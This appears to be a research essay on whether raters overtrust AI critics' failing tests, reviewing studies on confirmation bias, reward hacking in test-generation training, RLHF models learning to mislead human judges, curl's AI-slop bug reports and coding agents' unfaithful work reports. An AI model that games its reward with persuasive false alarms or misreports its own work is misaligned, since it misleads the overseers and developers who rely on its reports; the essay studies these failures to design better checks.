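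A rater can reason well and still believe a false alarm. When flaws are common and tests seldom fail on sound programs, a rater who believes every failure will occasionally be wrong but is still right to rely on the tests. A single wrong verdict therefore can't show that a rater trusts tests too much. To establish that, researchers have to compare the rater's confidence with the results of many similar tests.

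### Why an artifact might mislead

The case for expecting overtrust runs as follows:

1. Running an artifact really does check some of the critic's claims.
2. Raters also give the artifact credit for claims that the run did not check.
3. Checking those other claims takes more work than looking at the result, so raters often skip it.
4. Raters therefore believe wrong critiques more often when the critiques come with artifacts.

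Running an artifact almost certainly checks something, but a rerun can't show that the expected value is right or that the test's conditions can arise in real use.

The extra work of checking those points ranges from seconds for some of Meta's engineers to an hour for Trębacz. Some experimental evidence suggests that difficulty matters. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Whether developers were told that an AI or a person had written the revision made no statistically detectable difference, so automation bias is unlikely to explain that result.

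Whether raters give artifacts undeserved credit is much less certain, and most of the evidence is indirect. The claim that they do also rests on the unstated assumption that an artifact doesn't make the critic's mistake easier to spot. A written complaint that `days_between` "miscounts days" is vague, but Test C specifically expects 3 days from 1 March to 3 March, so a rater who remembers that the end day doesn't count can reject it at once. Artifacts could therefore help raters reject some wrong critiques while making others more convincing.

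Even if the conclusion is true, it would not by itself prove overtrust. Critiques with failing tests may be right more often than critiques without them, in which case a sensible rater would believe more of them, including some that are wrong.

### More confident after checking

The closest evidence on how checking affects confidence comes from questions about law, medicine and language. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people judging answers from an AI they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

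In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. The researchers had recorded the model's answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. After the conversation, participants' odds on the model's answer were about 4.5 times higher when it was right and 2.2 times higher when it was wrong. Participants could partly tell good answers from bad, but they still moved towards the bad ones. They got 71% of the questions right in the end, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's recorded answer.

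In the second study, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct before seeing it, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Research made participants more confident in both right and wrong answers, although the increase was smaller for wrong ones. The same happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

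Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The answer to one Lojban question, for example, depended on whether a particular word means "cry". Someone who confirmed that GPT-4 had translated the rest of the sentence correctly might feel surer of GPT-4's conclusion without having checked that word. A rater who reruns a failing test may make the same mistake by becoming surer of the whole critique when the reproduced output confirms only part of it.

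Another possible explanation is that online sources also seemed to support GPT-4's wrong answers, so people would have moved towards them even without knowing what GPT-4 had said. Ten further participants who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers got 73% right, about the same as the others, but ten people are too few to tell which explanation is right. The study makes undeserved credit more plausible, but none of its questions involved code or anything to run, so it doesn't show that executable evidence produces such credit.

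One result from the first study suggests that one-sided evidence contributes to the problem. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. The odds they gave the model's answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other half, and they were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. A critic's artifact is also one-sided, because the critic chose it to support the claimed flaw.

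### Running the code and looking at the output

Surveys suggest that programmers often judge AI-written code by whether it runs. In a survey published in November 2026, Latif and colleagues asked 116 software developers in Bangladesh how they check such code. Respondents could choose several methods.

| Method | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Run the code and check the output | 73.3% |
| Trace the logic mentally | 66.4% |
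| Use unit tests | 26.7% |
| Ask a colleague to review it | 20.7% |

Only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all (99.1%) had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Developers who read more carefully reported fewer such cases (correlation −0.53), although conscientious people may simply give better answers to both questions.

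Some of the bugs developers described would not have shown up in any quick demonstration. One AI-written fix silently disabled the checks on user input, but the program still appeared to work because ordinary input didn't need them. In such cases, developers had taken a successful run as evidence about behaviour that the run didn't test.

The comparison with raters is limited because these developers were deciding whether to accept code that worked, while a rater decides whether to accept a complaint that code has failed. Developers usually hope their program works, but a rater may have no such stake in the critic's claim. Two-thirds of the developers said that they trace the logic as well, so the 73.3% figure doesn't mean that most look only at the output.

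Scientists who write code report similar habits. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), researchers described a recent programming task for which they had used AI and explained how they had judged the result. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 19.4% reading it, and 2.8% a test suite.

O'Brien and colleagues also asked the researchers how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to the checks they mentioned. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. If raters behave similarly, their certainty about a flaw may be a poor guide to whether they checked the expected value or only reran the test. But the accounts were short, and the researchers may have done checks they didn't mention, which could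 hide a real connection.

### Judging whether the expected value is right

A rater who reads the test closely still has to decide whether its oracle is correct, and people find this hard even for small programs. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested 30 computing students at two Korean universities on invariants generated by a tool called Daikon. Invariants are statements that seem to hold whenever a program runs, such as that the number of items in a stack is never negative. Testers can use an invariant as an oracle and count any run that violates it as a failure. But Daikon monitors only some of the possible runs, so some of the invariants it generates are false.

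Each student received one of three Java classes, the largest with about 150 statements, and spent 20 to 25 minutes writing their own invariants to get to know the code. They then marked 84 to 127 of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect. The researchers had already tried to break every invariant with large numbers of random tests and examined by hand those that no test broke.

Students wrongly accepted an average of 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect invariants, depending on the class and the university. They wrongly rejected 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct ones. Staats and colleagues had expected people to accept an invariant unless they could think of a counterexample, and the higher error rate for incorrect invariants fits this. Neither grades nor programming experience explained who did well.

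A rater who accepts an expected value unless an objection comes to mind would believe many false alarms. The students, however, accepted wrong oracles on paper printouts, without seeing them run, so the study doesn't show whether a run would make people more likely to accept one. Their task was also easier than a rater's in one respect. They only had to decide whether an invariant matched what the program already did, which they could check in the code, while a rater has to know what the program should do.

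Studies of beginners are hard to apply here. *Students' alternative standards for correctness* (Ben-David Kolikant, 2005) found that students might call a program correct even after seeing it behave incorrectly. A later paper, *So My Program Doesn't Run!*, describes an experiment with three programs that always produced the expected output but sometimes added unrequested output. Many students called them "relatively correct" because they worked for many inputs.

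A beginner with this view might assume that a test is sound because it runs, but might also dismiss a failing test that reveals a real flaw, reasoning that one failure matters little if the program usually works. The later paper found something similar among 159 high-school students, who rarely judged a faulty algorithm entirely incorrect even when they had recognised the error. They gave it partial credit for the steps that were right. Beginners may therefore trust some failing tests too little, and people whom developers hire to judge code should have stricter standards in any case.

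### Evidence that people and models become suspicious

Many experienced reviewers say they do not give AI-written work credit just because its tests pass. In a survey published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written by AI. One question was what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it.

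| What most often suffices | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through all the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |

Forty-four respondents chose tests for human-written changes and their own reasoning for AI-written ones, while six did the reverse. Yet when a change contained complicated logic, more respondents said they would run or inspect the tests if an AI had written it (65.0%) than if a person had (52.1%). One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Respondents seemed to treat the tests as something to examine rather than accept.

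This is good evidence against assuming that every rater will be credulous, since the respondents had reviewed real changes and most had seen at least ten by AI. But it concerns passing tests that support a change. Distrust of AI could make a failing test either more or less convincing, because an AI may have written both the code and the critique. A reviewer who expects AI-written code to contain hidden mistakes may be quick to believe a test that seems to reveal one. A false alarm could also easily leave a reviewer with a doubt they can't resolve in time. In the same survey, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change in that situation, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change.

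Surveys also miss some of these cases, because a rater who never discovered that an alarm was false can't report having believed it. Respondents may describe how they think they should review code, even if they do less when they are busy.

Experiments with AI judges avoid that problem because researchers can plant errors and count the verdicts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the models always saw a customer review that revealed any violation. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendations and reviews the same but changed the account of how an assistant had reached its choice. Some recommendations came with no account, and others came with up to eight steps, including a claim to have double-checked the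 requirement that the wrong recommendations broke.

The models rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations regardless of the account, but each increase in the account's detail raised their odds of rejecting a correct one by 44%. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations that had no account and 60% of those with the most detailed account. Naming the restaurants reduced these mistakes substantially, but three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed.

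If raters reacted to a critic's artifacts in this way, they would reject more critiques, including correct ones. There are good reasons to doubt that human raters would do the same. The accounts were prose, so no judge saw anything run, and the evidence needed to catch each error was always in view. A rater facing a misread specification may have to find that evidence. Reading a long test carefully also takes time and effort for a person but not for a model, so AI judges are a poor guide to what people skip. The five models disagreed with one another, which makes conclusions about people even riskier.

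### An experiment with planted false alarms

None of these studies compares how often people believe wrong critiques with and without a failing test. An experiment could do so directly.

Researchers would collect an AI critic's critiques of programs that have clear written specifications. Independent engineers would establish which critiques are right, and the researchers would then choose equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The wrong critiques should contain mistakes that the critic made on its own, because mistakes invented for the experiment might be too easy to spot. They should include tests that fail for an unrelated reason, tests with an unrealistic mock, and tests based on a misread specification. Every test should fail consistently, so that raters cannot spot the wrong critiques just by rerunning the tests.

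Each critique would exist in four versions with the same opening prose.

| Version | What the rater receives |
|---|---|
| Prose only | The written critique |
| Worked example | The critique, with a description of what the test does, what it expects and what happened |
| Recorded run | The critique, the test's code and its failing output |
| Live run | The same as the recorded run, with the means to run the test |

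The worked example matters because a test also gives the rater a specific input and an expected result, which may be persuasive even when only described in words. If raters believe more wrong critiques after a live run than after a worked example, the code or the act of running it has made those critiques more convincing. Comparing the live run with the recorded run would help show which.

No rater would judge the same program twice, and the researchers would rotate the versions among raters so that every critique appears equally often in all four versions. Since the opening prose never changes, its fluency can't explain a difference between versions. To measure automation bias separately, the researchers could tell some raters that an AI wrote the critiques and others that a person did.

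Raters would estimate the probability that the flaw is real after reading the opening prose, and again after examining whatever came with it. Raters given only prose would have the same amount of time to study the program. The researchers would tell everyone in advance that half the critiques are wrong and that every attached test fails. A failing test then carries no information, because the test fails whether the critique is right or wrong ($d$ and $a$ are both 100%, so $d/a$ is 1). Raters can do better than guessing only by examining the claim, the test and the specification. If their average confidence in the live-run version is 75% although only half the critiques are right, they are overconfident by 25 points. Comparing the two ratings would show how much of that overconfidence the artifact added.

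This arrangement makes overtrust easy to measure but is somewhat artificial. Outside the experiment, a failing test is often evidence of a flaw, so raters may have sensible habits that mislead them here. A second experiment could use a realistic mixture, in which tests fail more often on flawed programs than on sound ones, and compare raters' confidence with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

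The main outcome would be the share of wrong critiques that raters believe in each version. The researchers would also need the share of right critiques that they believe, since a test that makes people believe everything will improve that figure too. Chen and colleagues separated these effects with two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines tell signals from noise. If $H$ is the share of right critiques that raters believe and $F$ the share of wrong ones, then

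$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that raters are better at telling right critiques from wrong ones. A lower $c$ means that they are readier to believe any critique. The invented results below show the difference.

| Invented result | Right critiques believed | Wrong critiques believed | $d'$ | $c$ |
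|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Live run, raters mostly more willing to believe | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Live run, raters better at judging | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

In the middle row, raters catch more real flaws with the tests than without them, but they also believe many more false alarms. Their accuracy is 65% with or without the tests, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the tests made no difference.

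To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong critiques believed, the experiment would need roughly 350 judgments of wrong critiques for each version. Ninety raters could supply 360 per version if each judged 16 wrong critiques, four in each version, along with 16 right ones. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because judgments by the same person or about the same program tend to be similar.

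To help explain any overtrust, the researchers should also record whether each rater reran the test, opened its code and consulted the specification, and how long they took. If raters are misled because they skip the laborious checks, those who reran the test without consulting the specification should be especially likely to believe tests with a wrong expected value. If raters who did consult it are misled just as often, they may be missing the mistake even when they look, as the students did with Daikon's invariants.

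## What happens when critics are rewarded for convincing artifacts

The experiment proposed above would test raters against a critic that stays the same. In practice, developers may also use raters' verdicts to train the critic, rewarding it whenever a rater accepts its claim. Let $p$ be the share of its critiques that are right, and let $H$ and $F$ again be the shares of right and wrong critiques that the rater accepts. The critic's average reward is then

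$$R = pH + (1-p)F.$$

The developers hope that training will raise $p$, the share of critiques that are right, but raising $F$, the share of wrong critiques that the rater accepts, also increases the reward. Suppose half the critiques are right, and the rater accepts 60% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.45. If the critic improves until 60% of its critiques are right, the average rises to 0.48. If it instead stays at half right but persuades the rater to accept 50% of its wrong critiques, the average rises to 0.55. Optimization pressure, which is training or selection that favours whatever scores well with the judge, true or not, therefore favours the more persuasive critic over the more accurate one.

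The rater's checks determine which wrong critiques are rewarded. If the rater reruns every test but never opens the specification, a test that fails because a package is missing gets no reward, but a test that expects the wrong value because the critic misread the specification can get the full reward. Training will then eliminate the broken tests but not the misreadings, so the critic's artifacts will look better even if its claims are no more accurate.

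This can happen without any dishonesty. A critic may make many honest attempts, after which somebody keeps only the persuasive ones. Training may also give a critic habits that raters misjudge, because those habits earned rewards. Deliberate deception requires the critic to have worked out that the code is sound and to choose an artifact that it expects the rater to believe anyway. A rater looking at a single misleading test usually can't tell which of these produced it.

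### Choosing one failure out of ten

Selection alone can ruin good evidence. In the earlier example, 5% of programs have the claimed flaw, and a test fails on 60% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones. One failing test then leaves a 24% chance that the flaw is real. Now suppose the critic writes ten tests for every program and attaches one that fails. The chance that at least one of ten tests fails on a sound program is

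$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

On a flawed program the chance is $1 - 0.4^{10}$, or 99.99%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the flaw is real:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9999}{0.05 \times 0.9999 + 0.95 \times 0.6513} \approx 7.5\%.$$

The rater sees the same thing in both cases, which is one program with one failing test.

| Tests written | At least one fails on a sound program | At least one fails on a flawed program | Chance of a real flaw after one chosen failure |
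|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 24% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% | 19% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 5.7% |

As the number of attempts grows, the last column approaches the 5% base rate, where a failure gives the rater no information. LIBRO, which writes tests from bug reports, makes 50 attempts per report. If each test had a 10% false-alarm rate, at least one of the 50 would fail on 99.5% of sound programs.

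These figures assume that the ten results are independent, given whether the program is flawed. Tests by one critic seldom are, because they may share a misreading or the same misused library. Dependence can raise or lower the chance that the flaw is real. If false alarms come in blocks, so that all ten tests fail on a tenth of sound programs and none fail on the rest, the extra tests flag no more sound programs but still help to find real flaws. The chance of a real flaw then rises to about 34%. If instead all ten tests find or miss a real flaw together while false alarms stay independent, the chance falls to 4.6%, slightly below the rater's starting estimate.

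The ten tests would be strong evidence if the rater saw all the results. Under the same independence assumption, six failures out of ten would make the flaw about 99% likely. One failure out of ten would make it about 0.02% likely, because a flawed program should have failed far more often. If the critic attaches that one failure and leaves out the nine passes, the rater sees weak evidence of a flaw, even though the full results are strong evidence that the program is sound.

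### Selection and learned habits

Training repeats this selection many times, and each round also changes the critic. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a related distinction between two ways it expects a coding agent to earn rewards for wrong work. Some wrong programs pass because the tests cover too little, and others because the agent exploits a leak, for example by fetching the official fix from the internet.

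Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much training adds to passive errors. The experiment used short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, which has about three tests per exercise. A companion project supplies about 105 extra tests for each. Zhang trained two identical small models on the same 250 exercises, one with the original tests as its reward and the other with the extra tests, and repeated the comparison from five random starting points.

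The weak tests rewarded many programs that the extra tests rejected. Zhang audited all 2,821 such cases and found that about 48% were wrong, while the rest reflected faults in the test suites. But the share of undeserved rewards was as high in the first steps of training as later, and it did not grow when Zhang trained the models for twice as long. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. The evidence therefore fits selection among existing errors better than a newly learned trick.

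The damage was also small. On exercises neither model had trained on, the model with weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind. But its training reward overstated its success by 8.4 points, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model much better than it was.

Two other model families gave similar results, but all three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the exercises were short. Zhang cites other work in which exploitation grew as training went on. Zhang also cites a study by Zhou, which found that picking the best of many answers according to an AI judge inflated scores just as training against that judge did. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem only by leaving the critic's parameters unchanged.

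### Wrong programs that pass an evaluator's tests

No human judged the programs in Zhang's experiment, but an earlier experiment tested whether training on a weak check also misleads people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) first observed people judging solutions to programming puzzles and found that these judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then trained a model with seven billion parameters, using the two simplest tests for each puzzle as a stand-in for human judgment and rewarding the model whenever its program passed both. Passing the two tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts less well, at 0.49.

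Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
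| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained, students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share that were correct barely changed. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, students accepted 18.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra mistakes did not come from less effort. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but with so few students the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

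Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which led students to rely more on tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the program written before training.

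In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the original experiment. Most of their criticism concerns a companion task, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that assigned rewards never saw the story. Under those conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it is unsurprising that it learned to give convincing answers instead. When the three supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared.

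Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they did not repeat the programming training or the study with students, so they have weakened the result but not overturned it.

One of the original findings suggests that the length limits are not the full explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers rather than for passing two tests, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. If that training had the same length limits, the weak reward must have caused much of the difference.

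Chandna and colleagues question how often ordinary training brings out the incentive to mislead, though they do not dispute that rewarding human approval creates one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some support for the broader concern. After training on human feedback, a model received the top rating for more than 80% of its responses, but in one benchmark it also made more unverified claims and used more of three other kinds of misleading language. Those responses were prose, so they show little about executable evidence.

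None of this demonstrates deliberate deception. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", but they mean that the developers did not intend it. They tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It was almost perfect on programs from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code on a hidden signal, but little better than guessing on the programs in their own study. The model in their study may have picked up a habit without distinguishing its wrong programs from its right ones, or the detector may have been unsuited to the task. Either way, developers can't rely on a method for catching planted sabotage to catch habits that training produced by accident.

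### From passing tests to failing ones

The students were deciding whether to accept a program because it passed tests, while a rater judging a critique decides whether to reject a program because it fails one. The rater's task is easier in one respect, because a failing test involves only one set of inputs and one expected value. If the rater checks those thoroughly, the only other possible source of error is the environment. A program that passes five tests, by contrast, can still be wrong on thousands of other inputs.

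However, the rater has less control than the students did. Each student chose the tests, and the model had to write programs that would pass tests it had never seen. A critic chooses the inputs, the expected value and any mocks, and submits them together, so it only has to anticipate the rater's tests if the rater writes some.

The 18.3-point increase is therefore no guide to how many more false alarms raters would believe. The danger of predictable checking probably does carry over. Training the model on two simple tests misled the students because their own tests were so similar, even though the model had never received their verdicts. If most raters rerun an artifact and look for a mismatch in the last line, a developer could automate that check and train a critic against it. The critic would learn to satisfy the check, and raters who work the same way would probably accept its mistakes.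 A rater who asked a developer what the function should return would be harder to satisfy this way.

### Rewards for models that write tests

Researchers who train models to write tests have had to deal with an obvious loophole. A test that expects the wrong answer fails on correct code, so a model rewarded for every failing test can earn rewards by writing incorrect tests.

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured the difficulty before trying to solve it. They gave models a task description and a faulty program and asked for a test $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its expected output. Let $f_r$ be a correct reference program and $f_b$ the faulty one. A useful test needs both an input that exposes the fault, so that $f_r(x) \neq f_b(x)$, and the right expected output, so that $y = f_r(x)$.

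The results below come from 170 programs with subtle faults. "Any test" means the model wrote a test from the description alone, and "failing test" means it also saw the faulty program and had to write a test that would fail on it. UTGen is a training method developed by Prasad and colleagues.

| Model and method | Input exposes the fault | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, any test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
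| Qwen2.5 7B, failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o, any test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, failing test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

When the smaller Qwen model looked for a failure, it chose more revealing inputs but made more mistakes about the correct outputs, so the number of useful tests barely increased. Inputs that expose a subtle fault tend to be unusual cases, whose correct outputs are also harder to work out. Neither GPT-4o nor a larger Qwen model showed this trade-off, so stronger models may avoid it, but both still made many mistakes.

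All 170 programs were faulty, but the middle column hints at what would happen with correct ones. On a correct program, a test of this kind fails exactly when its expected output is wrong. If the models were equally accurate on correct programs, 59% of the smaller model's "failing" tests and 40% of GPT-4o's would raise false alarms. Those models are now old, and current ones would surely do better, but both rates are far above the 10% assumed in the selection example.

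UTGen teaches by example and has no reward for failures:

1. A language model alters a correct reference program to create a faulty one.
2. The model proposes inputs, and the system keeps those on which the two programs disagree.
3. The system runs the reference program to obtain the expected output, so every example has the right answer.
4. The model writes an explanation of why that output is correct, and then trains on the finished examples.

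When the trained model writes tests for new code, it has no reference program to supply the correct outputs, so Prasad and colleagues have it predict each expected output eight times and keep the test only if more than half the predictions agree. Without this vote, a model using the tests could repair 26.2% of faulty programs, down from 37.5%. The vote filters out occasional slips but not a misreading that most of the eight predictions share.

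Later systems use reinforcement learning and must close the loophole in the reward itself. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds up three equally weighted terms: one for a correct expected output, one for a failure on the faulty program, and one for an answer in the required format. The model can earn the failure term only if the expected output is correct. The table shows why that condition matters, with each term worth 1.

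| Test | Reward without the condition | Reward with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Right expected output, exposes the fault | 3 | 3 |
| Right expected output, misses the fault | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong expected output, fails | 2 | 1 |

The condition gives a valid test that finds nothing a higher reward than a test that fails for a bad reason. Without it, both would get the same reward. ATGen also keeps replacing the faulty programs with others that the current tests miss, so the model can't keep earning rewards for catching the same easy faults. Of the tests written by its larger model, 37.0% had the right answer and exposed the fault, compared with 16.2% for a UTGen model of the same size.

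Other reward schemes block different shortcuts. *Ockhamareto* (2026) scores a whole set of tests by

$$q = 0.2 \cdot \text{corr} + 0.8 \cdot \text{mut},$$

where corr is the share of tests that pass on the reference program and mut is the share of deliberately damaged copies that the tests catch. A set that doesn't run scores zero. The formula gives no credit for the number of lines a test executes, because a model could earn that credit with assertions that run the code and check almost nothing. The term for damaged copies has to ignore tests that also fail on the reference program. Otherwise a set of tests that always fails would catch every damaged copy and score 0.8.

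UTRL, another system, trains a test writer and a program writer against each other. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) says it rewards tests for being valid and for telling good programs from bad ones. According to *RM -RF* (2026), a small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. But *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that UTRL still needs reference programs during training. A similar system, CURE, doesn't need them but relies on tests already known to be correct.

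All these rewards discourage trivial failures by comparing the test with something trustworthy. New software has no reference program, so if developers want to train a critic on it, the rater has to decide whether the test's expected output is right. Suppose the rater always recognises a right output but mistakes a wrong one for right with probability $q$. Under ATGen's scheme, a failing test with a wrong expected output then gets an average reward of $1 + 2q$, while a passing test with a right one gets 2. The wrong test gets the higher reward once $q$ exceeds one half. In the experiment with Daikon's invariants, students accepted between 26% and 59% of the incorrect ones, so $q$ could plausibly exceed one half for some raters.

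Another limitation of UTGen and ATGen as training for critics is that they show the model only faulty programs, so it never practises reporting that it has found nothing wrong. A critic trained only this way might keep looking for a failure in sound code until it created one.

### curl's bug bounty

People respond to similar incentives. From 2019, the curl project paid anyone who reported a real vulnerability, and the penalty for a false report was very small. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reporter's reputation score, but anyone could open a new account.

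In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl had paid more than \$90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or roughly \$1,100 each. At that rate, a report with only a 1% chance of success would earn \$11 on average, and someone using an AI model can produce one in minutes. Checking a report took much longer, because three or four people each spent at least half an hour on it, and sometimes as long as three hours. Only about 5% of reports in the first half of 2025 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent at least 30 hours for every one it found.

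About a fifth of the reports in that period were what Stenberg calls AI slop. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that named a nonexistent function and included a debugger session, a crash and processor register contents that the model had invented. Reports like this imitate executable evidence without supplying any, and a maintainer who tries to reproduce the crash will fail.

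The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In an announcement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Six months earlier, Stenberg thought many reporters believed they were helping, and he doubted that removing the money would stop them. An honest reporter who trusts an AI model can send the same false report as a dishonest one who hopes for a payment, so the number of false reports doesn't show how many people meant to deceive.

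The reports soon improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) described slop as no longer a problem. curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. By October, according to *ignore the slop*, every recent report had involved AI, invented reports had practically vanished, and producing a good reproducer took "just a prompt or two".

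In the remaining mistakes, the code really does misbehave, but few or no users will ever notice. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) criticizes AI models for finding strange sequences of options that no real program is likely to use. Many of the findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in November had the same weakness. Most were ordinary bugs that the scanner had labeled as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg described the problems as more theoretical than those that users report. A maintainer can dismiss an invented crash by running the code, but dismissing these claims requires knowing how people use curl.

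One would expect that change if reporters had adapted to what maintainers could easily check, but also if the models had simply become better at finding bugs and running code.

The effect of ending payments is equally hard to separate from that of better AI models, because the two changes came within weeks of each other. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub and back during the same period. Stenberg mostly credits better tools, and told etn.se, in *New problem*, that countless other projects had seen the same change. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, agreed in an informal poll. curl's decision to stop paying can't have improved the reports that reached the Linux kernel, so better tools probably explain much of the change.

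The decision may still have helped curl by driving away people who only wanted the money. Even without payment, reporters had some reason to exaggerate, since a confirmed vulnerability brings more public credit than an ordinary bug. Comparing projects that kept paying throughout 2026 with similar ones that stopped or had never paid would give a better estimate of how much the money mattered.

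## What to run and what to show a rater

No single check covers all five claims behind a failing test. Someone other than the critic can rerun the test on a clean machine to confirm the output, run it on a trusted, correct version of the code (a control run) to find the cause, and replace mocks with the real components. Running the test can't confirm that the expected value is right, so the critic should quote the sentence of the specification that requires that value and let the rater compare the value with the sentence.

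The table applies these checks to the four `days_between` tests. The control is a copy of the function with a leap-year rule added by someone other than the critic. The sentence from the specification is "count the start day but not the end day".

| Test | Fresh run | Control run | Real components | Quoted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing package | Catches it, if the rater reads where the run stopped | Catches it: still fails | Misses it: no mock to replace | Misses it |
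| B: 30-day January | Misses it | Catches it: still fails | Catches it: now passes | Misses it: 31 is right |
| C: counts the end day | Misses it | Catches it: still fails | Misses it: no mock to replace | Catches it: the answer is 2 |
| D: real flaw | Fails again | Passes | Still fails | Supports the expected 2 |

Only the control run catches all three false alarms, but raters seldom have a correct version that the critic didn't write. They can often find a substitute, though some are misleading. For example, Python's date subtraction also counts the first day and leaves out the last, so it could stand in for a corrected `days_between`. Tests A and C fail on it, as they should. But Test B passes, because Python's subtraction doesn't use the calendar module that the critic replaced. The rater would see the test pass on trusted code and fail on `days_between`, and would blame the function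 for a mistake in the mock. It is safer to remove the mocks before running the tests on a substitute.

An earlier version of the function is a good control only if the critic claims that a recent change introduced the flaw. Test D, for example, shows a real flaw even though it also fails on every earlier version that lacks a leap-year rule.

Without any reference, raters have to fall back on weaker methods, such as AssertFlip's passing run or the model judgements in Issue2Test and FalseCrashReducer.

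### The record of a run and the critic's account of it

A critic may also describe its run in words, and the description may claim more than the run established. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens when agents report on their own work. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the commands and outputs that came before it. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

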